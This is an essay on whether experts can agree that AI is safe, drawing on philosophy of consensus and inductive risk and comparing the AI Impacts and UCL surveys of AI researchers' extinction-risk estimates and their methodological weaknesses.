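# Can experts reach a consensus on AI safety? Specialisation, contested criteria and conflicting interests

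## What it would mean for experts to agree that AI is safe

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. The dangers range from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Most of the public argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the people arguing increasingly appeal to what experts agree on. Other fields have produced expert consensus statements for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change writes them about the climate, and the US National Institutes of Health has written them about medical treatments.

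An expert consensus is agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of the people competent to judge it. Two obstacles to a consensus on AI safety are obvious. Research has split into specialties with their own methods and vocabularies, and the result of a safety test can make a company lose a product or a state lose its lead over a rival. The claim that experts would be agreeing on is less obvious.

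### Turning "AI is safe" into a claim

"AI is safe" is too vague for experts to agree or disagree with, because it doesn't specify the system or the harm. The system might be a spam filter or a model that writes and runs its own programs, and the harm might be an insult or an epidemic. A safety claim is a statement that a given AI system, or kind of system, has at most a given probability of causing a given harm under given conditions of use.

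Take an invented frontier model, M. "M is safe" gets a little better as "M will not help anyone make a biological weapon", which at least names a system and a harm. But no honest engineer can promise "never", so the claim needs a probability, and the probability needs a period and a setting. A full version might run:

> In the twelve months after release, if the public can use model M only through the company's website with its filters on, the chance that M gives decisive help to a pathogen attack that kills more than 1,000 people is below 1 in 10,000.

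"Decisive" means that the attack would have failed without M. The sentence is clumsy, but people can now argue about it and see what denying it means. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 denies the claim but still fully expects the year to pass without an attack.

The conditions are the easiest part of the claim to leave out, and they often matter most. Suppose the company publishes M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it at home without filters. M has not changed, but the evidence for the claim no longer covers its use. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, describes a real mistake of this sort. In 1986 radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in the north of England. Scientists predicted that caesium levels in the grass and the lambs would soon fall, but the predictions repeatedly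 failed. Their model came from observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium and keeps it out of plants, and it was accurate for that soil. Cumbria has acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and the roots take it up.

### Four ways to disagree about model M

Experts can read the full claim about M and still part ways, for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

Experts may disagree about facts. One biologist thinks the hard part of making a pathogen is laboratory skill, which written answers can't teach. Another thinks a chatbot can teach much of that skill if the user asks it what went wrong at each failed step. An experiment could change at least one of their minds. It would give novices a harmless task of similar difficulty, half of them with M and half with a search engine, and compare how many in each group finish.

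Such an experiment doesn't help when people disagree about a definition. Two engineers read the same log, in which M declines to describe a dangerous procedure and then names the textbook chapter that does. One records this as a refusal and the other as assistance. Reading more logs would not resolve their disagreement, because they define refusal differently.

People who agree on the facts and the definitions can still disagree because their values differ. Suppose two officials both accept that the chance of a deadly attack is 1 in 10,000. One thinks cheaper drug research and free tutoring for millions of people justify the risk, and the other thinks no one may impose that risk on strangers.

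People also disagree about who counts as an expert. Suppose 90 percent of the engineers who build such models accept the claim, but only 30 percent of biosecurity specialists do. A survey of 100 people from each group would find 60 percent support. A survey of 400 engineers and 100 biosecurity specialists would find 78 percent, without anyone changing their mind. Neither group has all the expertise needed to assess the claim, so it is tempting for each to judge matters that belong to the other's field. Miller gives the example of an advisory panel that Israel's National Security Council set up in May 2020 to plan the way out of coronavirus restrictions. Its members were mostly physicists who had never done research on health.

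It is hard to set a rule for who belongs to a scientific community. *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (Stegenga, 2014) illustrates the problem with Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist, and Kary Mullis, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who both denied that HIV causes AIDS. If membership requires assent to the community's main hypothesis, every community has a consensus automatically. If it requires active research on the hypothesis, both men are excluded for not doing that research, which is a legitimate reason. Active research is the more sensible test, but it introduces a bias in the case of AI, because people who think a danger is imaginary seldom spend a career studying it.

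### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a large majority of experts accepts the claim about M. A minister who cannot check the biology or the software wants to know whether their agreement is a reason to believe it. Miller, writing about consensus in general in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that agreement supports a claim when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, and that one has to rule out the rival explanations first.

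Experts who agree may be right only by luck, like a person who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. They may also share an error. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller thinks this view lasted for several unconnected reasons. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists accepted that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had patented antacids to sell to chronic patients. In 1984 Barry Marshall argued for the bacterial theory by infecting himself with the bacterium and curing himself with antibiotics.

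Experts may also claim in public to agree when they do not. In the 1950s the US National Academy of Sciences convened geneticists to advise on safe levels of radiation. According to Stegenga, who draws on work by John Beatty, their estimates of the danger differed by more than a thousandfold. Yet they published a report announcing "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. It is easy to imagine AI researchers having both motives.

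None of this requires unanimity. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker holds that a single dissenter is enough to break a consensus. Miller replies that if each of 100 people has a 95 percent chance of believing a claim, the chance that all 100 believe it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 percent. (This assumes that the 100 form their beliefs independently, which colleagues who read each other's papers do not.) One should therefore expect a few dissenters even when the evidence is good. How much agreement is enough is a separate question, and some writers name a threshold, such as 95 percent.

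Three conditions together, on Miller's account, make shared knowledge the likeliest explanation. All three are matters of degree.

Social calibration means that the parties use the same terms in the same sense and accept the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of its absence is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates signed a common text but could each interpret key phrases, such as "reproductive rights", as they liked. A thousand researchers could likewise sign the statement "AI must be safe" while meaning different things by "safe". The condition also casts doubt on polls. Steve Fuller, a social epistemologist, points out that pollsters do not check whether everyone understands a question in the same way, and that rewording it can change how much agreement they find.

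Apparent consilience of evidence means that several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and that the group has not ignored or suppressed contrary evidence. For M, these kinds might be the trial with novices, attempts by hired attackers to get past the filters, and records of how people misused earlier models. A thousand followers who repeat one guru's opinion add no weight to it. Similarly, if every expert relies on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, their agreement rests on a single piece of evidence.

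Social diversity means that the people who agree differ in such things as employer, funding, politics and background. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study. We then learn that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The studies themselves have not changed, but shared knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the agreement.

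Each condition has met objections. Fuller thinks shared terms and standards are not enough, because they can hide deep differences of understanding that emerge later. Miller replies with the example of quantum mechanics, whose rival interpretations give different accounts of what the world is like but use exactly the same mathematics, so the consensus covers only the mathematics. That seems right, but it is a problem for AI, because much of the field has no shared formalism.

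Diversity is the most disputed of the three. Stegenga grants that it usually helps a group consider more evidence, but values it only as a means to that end, since in principle it is neither necessary nor sufficient for weighing all the evidence. At one conference on how influenza spreads, some infectious-disease physicians dismissed evidence that did not come from randomised trials, so including their discipline risked narrowing the evidence considered. Too much breadth can also prevent agreement altogether, as a climate panel with enough climate sceptics would never reach a conclusion. Miller concedes that diversity causes friction, but answers that homogeneous groups often cannot see what they are missing, and that in the tobacco case, looking at who the researchers are is what exposes the weakness of the evidence.

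Stegenga's argument is stronger when applied to a panel of specialists with time and access to the data. The minister cannot audit the studies but can find out who paid for them, so diversity is more useful to her than to the panel. The philosopher Gasparri also objects that the conditions help people recognise a good consensus but do not explain how experts come to trust one another and reach agreement. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, accordingly classes the account as one that indicates knowledge rather than one that produces it.

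The conditions also conflict in a divided field. Researchers within one specialty share terms and standards, but they also tend to share training, employers and methods. Including more specialties improves diversity but worsens calibration. A consensus that fails the conditions may still be correct, but the agreement itself adds no support beyond the experts' reasons.

### How sure is sure enough

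The claim about M contains the figure 1 in 10,000, and someone has to choose it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that such choices are moral ones and that scientists cannot avoid them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

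Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. It arises in ordinary statistics. Suppose M's makers want to show that it gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of some kind. They need about 30,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure to say so with 95 percent confidence and about 46,000 for 99 percent, and mathematics alone can't determine which level to use.

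Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) uses the same argument to conclude that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should assign probabilities and leave the decision to whoever must act. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. Whether a scientist should accept that the batch is clean depends on whether it is for children or pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. The same hypothesis can inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of confidence can suit them all.

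This is an attractive division of labour for AI, and Jeffrey's own method of decision shows how it would work. He multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each possible act, and picks the act with the larger total. Apply this to the release of a model. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *B* the benefit if the model is safe and *L* the loss if it is not, and count keeping the model back as zero. The expected value of release is

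(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

Release pays when this is above zero, that is, when *B* is greater than *p*(*B* + *L*), and so when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

| Benefit *B* | Loss *L* | Release pays if *p* is below | Value of release at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | +0.90 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | +0.50 |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | −4.00 |

Two experts who both put the probability of harm at 5 percent will therefore reach opposite verdicts if one thinks the loss would be 9 times the benefit and the other thinks 99 times. If asked whether the model is safe, they would seem to disagree about the science, although they agree on the probability of harm. Conversely, experts who put *p* at 2 percent and at 8 percent will both recommend release if both take *L* to be 9, and a survey would show a consensus even though their estimates differ by a factor of four.

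The formula assumes that withholding a model is worth exactly zero, which is rarely true. If withholding has value *W*, the threshold becomes (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + *L*). When *B* is 1 and *L* is 99, a government that sets *W* at −1 because it expects a rival to gain from its delay doubles its threshold from 1 to 2 percent. The formula also ignores that the benefit and the loss fall on different people. A company that collects the whole benefit of 1 but would bear only 9 of the 99 in losses will tolerate a 10 percent chance of harm, while the public should tolerate only 1 percent. Some statisticians see no grounds for assigning a probability in cases like this. One alternative is Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad. If *W* is zero, the rule forbids release whenever *L* is above zero, and Jeffrey calls it extremely pessimistic.

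Rudner anticipated the proposal that experts could report *p* and keep their values out of it. He objected that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. But a person can be 80 percent confident of rain without having accepted a further theory about their own confidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed. She still defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, who have to choose what to tell a minister as well as what to believe, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

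Heather Douglas gives the stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists make value judgments earlier, before they have any probability to report. Her main case is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed dioxin to rats for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists have read the same slides of the livers three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and got different tumour counts each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they voted, and their report declared a "consensus" wherever four of them agreed. The new counts led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

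A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers and expose the public, while one who calls them all malignant will burden industry needlessly. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but at the two higher doses the livers were visibly poisoned, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, which contained most of the doubtful growths. Douglas argues that when the evidence leaves a choice open, the harm each error would do is a legitimate reason for choosing, though this does not license scientists to see what they wish to see. She adds that the harm falls on somebody whether or not the scientist thinks about it.

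AI evaluations, the structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves, involve the same kind of choice. Suppose testers send M 1,000 dangerous requests. Ten answers are clearly harmful and 40 are borderline, like the refusal that names the textbook chapter. The harmful share is 1 percent if the borderline answers count as harmless and 5 percent if they count as harmful. If a regulator uses that share as its estimate of *p* and thinks the loss would be 49 times the benefit, the threshold is 2 percent, so whether M falls below it depends on how the graders classify the borderline answers.

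A defender of Jeffrey can rightly say that the testers should publish both figures, but that deals with only one of their choices. They also decided which requests to write, which odd results to discard as glitches, and how long to keep trying before recording a failure. A minister who receives the final percentage will not hear about most of these choices.

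## Two surveys of AI researchers that seem to contradict each other

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked other AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported that only 3.4 percent of the answers named existential risk.

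The two teams drew opposite conclusions. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, says that most AI researchers do not find the idea of advanced AI destroying humanity far-fetched. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the London team's summary of its own survey, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

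### A probability and a ranking

Both results can be true, because researchers gave a probability in one survey and the other recorded only their top concern. A researcher might see a 5 percent chance that AI will one day end humanity and be almost certain that fake videos will disrupt her country's next election. She would honestly answer "5" in the first survey and "fake videos" in the second. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and three of them worried about it most, the two surveys would produce roughly the results they did.

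One answer also does not determine the other. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent may still name it as a concern, because nothing else about AI worries him.

This removes the contradiction, but the answers are still odd, because five percent of eight billion people is 400 million, and it is hard to think of a number for misinformation that comes near it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, noticed a similar oddity within the 2023 results. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Thezvi remarks that such a belief would call for "extreme" concern, which the answers on concern did not seem to match.

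In the London survey, 87 percent of respondents thought that the benefits of AI at least balance its risks, and 9 percent thought that the risks are greater. Under Jeffrey's decision rule, someone who puts the probability of harm at 5 percent should go ahead only if the loss would be less than 19 times the benefit. Few people would consider human extinction so small a loss. A researcher who holds both the median view of the first survey and the majority view of the second has therefore probably not multiplied the probability by the size of the loss, or gives little weight to distant events, or does not mean "5 percent" as betting odds. The surveys do not show which explanation is correct, because no respondent is known to have answered both.

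### Where the 3.4 percent comes from

In the UCL survey, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher went through a tenth of them and came up with 65 categories, or codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes and assigned up to three to each answer.

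The largest code was malicious use, with 10.6 percent of answers. Misuse had 9.9 percent, misinformation 8.8 and the effect on jobs 7.1. So no single worry dominates, and 3.4 percent looks less tiny beside a leader with 10.6. Several other codes also sit close to existential risk:

| Code | Share of answers | What a typical answer feared |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions by AI whose aims may not match ours |
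| Existential risk | 3.4% | AI taking over, human extinction |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% | Human-level AI arriving before people have made it safe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans losing power as AI becomes more capable |
| Total, if no answer has two of these codes | 10.0% | |

The total is a maximum because it may count some people more than once. If someone wrote, "We will lose control of these systems and they will wipe us out," a coder could reasonably file the answer under both alignment and existential risk. If the codes overlapped as much as possible, the true figure would be 4.0 percent, the share of the largest code. So between 149 and 372 people gave an answer of this broad kind.

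Some answers must have received more than one code, because the percentages in the published table add up to about 137, or roughly 1.4 codes per answer. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided double counting for one group of codes. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8 percent, and nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the four codes in the table overlap as little as those do, about 9 percent of answers mentioned at least one of the four, but that is a guess.

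Combining these codes at all is a judgment, like the pathologists' decisions about doubtful growths in rat livers. The case for including answers about unaligned AI making high-stakes decisions is weaker, because they might refer to mortgages. The case for including disempowerment is better. The UCL scheme codes it separately from extinction, but the AI Impacts question puts permanent and severe disempowerment in the same class as extinction. Adding the "advanced AI" code, which covers superintelligent or sentient systems and accounts for 2.0 percent, raises the maximum to 12.0 percent, above malicious use. But a critic could merge malicious use with misuse, which would put the everyday worries far ahead again.

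If a biologist fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to make a pathogen, the team would probably code her answer as malicious use. In the AI Impacts survey, the same fear would raise her estimate of the probability of extinction, because most versions of the question do not specify whether the AI or its user causes it. The 3.4 percent is a correct count of one category, but it depends on where the team drew the boundaries. A fair reading is that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 10 researchers named a worry that safety researchers would call existential, and that the rest worried more about something else.

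### Where the 5 percent comes from

AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways. Every respondent got a question about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". Those who reached the end of the survey also got one of three versions of another question, assigned at random. The first version was about the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. The third repeated the first but added a limit of 100 years.

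The median was 10 percent for the version about loss of control and 5 percent for each of the others. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Respondents saw a randomly chosen version, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. Naming a cause seems to have made extinction feel more probable.

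Survey researchers call this a framing effect, meaning that different wordings of the same question get different answers. The survey contains a much larger one. AI Impacts asked some participants when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, and the second date should be no later than the first.

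| Chance reaches | Machines outperform humans at every task | Machines can fully automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

The answers to nearly the same question therefore differ by 69 years at the 50 percent mark, and a newspaper could report either date as what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts pointed out in its own summary that the two questions "got very different answers", as they had in earlier years, and that individuals also disagreed a lot.

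The four extinction questions resemble one another far more than the two questions about dates do, since all four ask for a percentage and mention extinction. Similar answers to them show that small changes of wording make little difference, but don't show the same for larger changes. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others did. So people might write "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely".

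Grace responds to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent and who wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if those too were clumsy attempts at a minuscule number. If careful thought led to tiny probabilities, one would expect lower figures from people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. As far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result. These are decent arguments against the idea that everyone means one in a million, but they don't establish that 5 percent is a better figure than 1 or 15, and Grace doesn't say that they do. She calls the experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and thinks their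 belief in a risk that isn't minuscule is more informative than the exact percentage.

She also concedes that nobody knows what the respondents had in mind. Some wrote comments about disasters other than extinction, so literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5 percent. People often shorten the result to "AI researchers see a 5 percent risk of extinction", which goes further than the question did.

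### Who was asked and who replied

The surveys drew on different populations and treated them differently.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People eligible | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of AI preprints, January 2020 to February 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Began answering | About 15% | 7.6% |
| Finished | About 14% | 5.3% |
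| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |

The AI Impacts team took its names from five conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address it could find. The UCL team took its names from arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before publication. It collected 43,325 papers in four AI-related categories, found 165,226 authors and invited a random selection of them. That list also includes engineers and scientists who apply AI, and social scientists who study it. Of those who replied, three quarters said their job mostly involved AI, and 77 percent were at universities or research organisations. The respondents worked in 92 countries, though the survey was only in English. Neither survey was aimed at specialists in AI safety, a much smaller group.

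Grace's survey had a higher response rate than UCL's, but the gap is smaller than she suggests. UCL's 7.6 percent is based on the 7,595 surveys that people started. They completed 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260, or 4.3 percent of the invitations, after excluding incomplete surveys and those without consent. Grace compares UCL's "4%" with her own 15 percent, which includes everyone who entered any answer. Counting only people who finished, the response rates are 5.3 percent for UCL and 14 percent for Grace.

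Neither rate is unusual for this kind of survey. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent but would predict only about 10 percent for an invitation list as long as hers. A low rate leaves room for non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who don't. Half of AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents, about 1,390 people, put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent or more. If we assume nothing about those who didn't respond, the survey shows only that at least 7 percent of the invited researchers hold that view. The same caution applies to the London survey, where the 3.4 percent is about 126 people out of nearly 100,000 invitations. Extending either result to AI researchers in general requires assuming that those who didn't respond hold similar views.

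A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), wrote that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the dangers, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently from those who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did stay away because of his opinions. He read the questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

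AI Impacts expected self-selection and tried to limit it. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risks, and it offered payment to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it asked about extinction. Around 15 percent of those who looked at the questions answered none, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction did not appear until the third.

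A moderate number of refusals like Dietterich's would not change the survey's headline result, but a large number would. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts that it is so many. Suppose the poll was right and all of these people, about 1,700 of them, would have answered below 5 percent. If the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the median for everyone invited lies at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. Grace reports that the 45th percentile is also 5 percent, so the headline would stay the same. But if half of the non-respondents were like Dietterich, the median would lie at about the 12th percentile, which is almost certainly much lower than 5 percent.

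Grace's best evidence against a large response bias comes from respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. When AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given the subject, only 10.3 percent chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was still 5 percent, and these people are unlikely to have filled in the survey to raise the alarm.

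That is persuasive about bias, but it raises doubt about whether the answers reflect expertise. The option "very little" came with the explanation "I can't remember thinking about this." If people with no memory of considering a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not draw on any special knowledge, and a minister who wants expert judgment will find it less impressive. In Miller's terms, shared knowledge is not the best explanation of an agreement among people who have not looked into the matter. Those who had thought more gave higher figures, which somewhat eases this doubt, although people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

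AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66 percent of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84 percent of the overall rate and gave higher extinction probabilities, so their lower participation would have lowered the result.

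Grace complains that the UCL paper doesn't appear to describe any such checks. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely, and that people who like answering such questions won't perfectly represent the field. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the 3.4 percent figure. An unpaid survey might attract people with strong views about AI and society, but those views could be about extinction or other issues, such as copyright.

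### Whether to ask for forecasts at all

The London team objects mainly to the question the AI Impacts survey asked, and would do so even if everybody had replied. It argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction wrongly assumes they have privileged access to the future. It also argues that the question allows for only one picture of the danger, and that a single probability hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. The team also mentions that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Dietterich similarly complained that asking people to put a number on extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

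The first of these points is hard to dispute. Training a neural network and forecasting what societies will do with it are different skills, and few AI researchers have the measured record of accurate prediction that defines a superforecaster. But the charge that probabilities hide variety applies only to the headline, because AI Impacts published the survey's individual answers, which range widely. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed them with open-source code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The UCL question about the greatest worry, by contrast, records no uncertainty, since a respondent who is sure that AI will destroy jobs and one who merely suspects it are both counted under "impact on jobs".

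The UCL paper makes a related claim, drawn from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed from it. A wide range of worries is weak support for this claim, because a hundred people could each be completely certain about a different danger.

On framing, Grace replies that half of the AI Impacts respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction had come up even as an example. She gives two reasons for asking about extinction anyway. The first is that people used to say nobody working in AI worries about it, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The survey refutes that claim even if every individual number is poor. The second is that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly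 well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be in charge. This reason is less convincing, because although a government does have to guess, it doesn't follow that machine-learning researchers are the people to ask. Economists or historians of technology might do as well. Grace says the answers should prompt more careful analysis and not serve as exact inputs.

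Critics have suggested that AI Impacts might skew its results to please funders who worry about existential risk. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went to the respondents, and she says it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. That is a reasonable defence of her honesty, but the UCL team's point was about the choice of topic. An organisation concerned with extinction will naturally ask about extinction, however honest its staff are. Similarly, the UCL researchers work on responsible innovation and public participation, and they asked about those subjects. They conclude that policymakers should attend to present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

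The two surveys also handled Fuller's worry about misread questions differently. AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while they answered, and rewrote questions that people misread. The London team asked whether "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks, is inevitable. It deliberately left the term undefined, and warns that the answers depend on what each person took it to mean. 51 percent thought such AI inevitable and 24 percent did not. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1 percent), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those with the worry and those who want speed may not be the same people, but the data don't fit a simple division between worried sceptics and carefree enthusiasts.

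### More recent answers

Both sets of answers are now more than two years old, which is a long time in AI. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and released the report in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that, of 1,580 researchers, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher now.

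This may not be a sharp rise from the 5 percent of 2023, because 51.4 percent of those asked about loss of control in that year's survey already gave 10 percent or more. For another version of the question, the share was as low as 37.8 percent. "Over half" is therefore a clear increase if it refers to the general question, but hardly any if it refers to loss of control. The sample is also smaller. Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who did not take part in 2024, and if that means at least 20,000, the response rate was below 8 percent, about half the rate of 2023.

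Opinion on the speed of development may have moved further. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reported that in 2023 a little over a third of respondents wanted slower progress, a similar share wanted it faster, and 27 percent were content with the current pace. Of all respondents, 15.6 percent chose "much faster", three times as many as chose "much slower". Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the UCL survey 29 percent agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and four in ten disagreed.

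*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This figure shows a shift of opinion since 2023, when it was about a third, only if the two surveys had similar samples and wording. Such a shift would be large, and it would fit the alarm about AI systems that improve themselves. But the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, so a researcher who wanted faster progress in medical imaging and a halt to the largest models could count as a supporter of speed in one survey and of slowing in the other. A majority for slowing down would also be unsurprising if the invitations to the new survey went mainly to people already interested in catastrophic risk.

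### What the respondents do agree on

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys agreed most clearly that research on minimising the risks of AI should have a higher priority than it had. In 2023, 70 percent thought so, and in 2024, 72 percent did. More than half in 2023 also thought that six dangers deserved substantial or extreme concern, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and greater inequality.

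That matches the UCL results better than the headlines suggest. The researchers UCL surveyed most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of harms, which were also the top three in a survey of the British public. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. More than 65 percent wanted some limit on the use of public text and images for training, and a majority thought industry has too much influence over research priorities.

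Other surveys reviewed by O'Donovan and colleagues found broadly similar results. Of 475 AAAI members, 77 percent prioritised an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the American public, wanted more regulation.

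Seventy percent is a large majority by the standards of this field, though well short of the 95 percent that some writers require for a consensus. These researchers also agree on a priority rather than on how safe AI is, since a researcher may want more work on risks because she thinks AI is dangerous or because she doesn't know whether it is. And "minimising the risks" is about as vague as "AI must be safe". One supporter may want money for better detectors of fake videos, and another for a reliable way to shut down a runaway system.

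## Forecasters and AI experts who debated extinction risk and stayed apart

A researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent in a survey never has to defend that figure to a colleague who would have said 0.1 percent, and she might give it up after an afternoon's argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice tested whether debate brings people closer together on the danger from AI, over four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023. The two sides did not come much closer either time.

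### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 172 questions, covering AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. Its participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The superforecasters had earned that title mostly by predicting political and economic events no more than two years away. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general.

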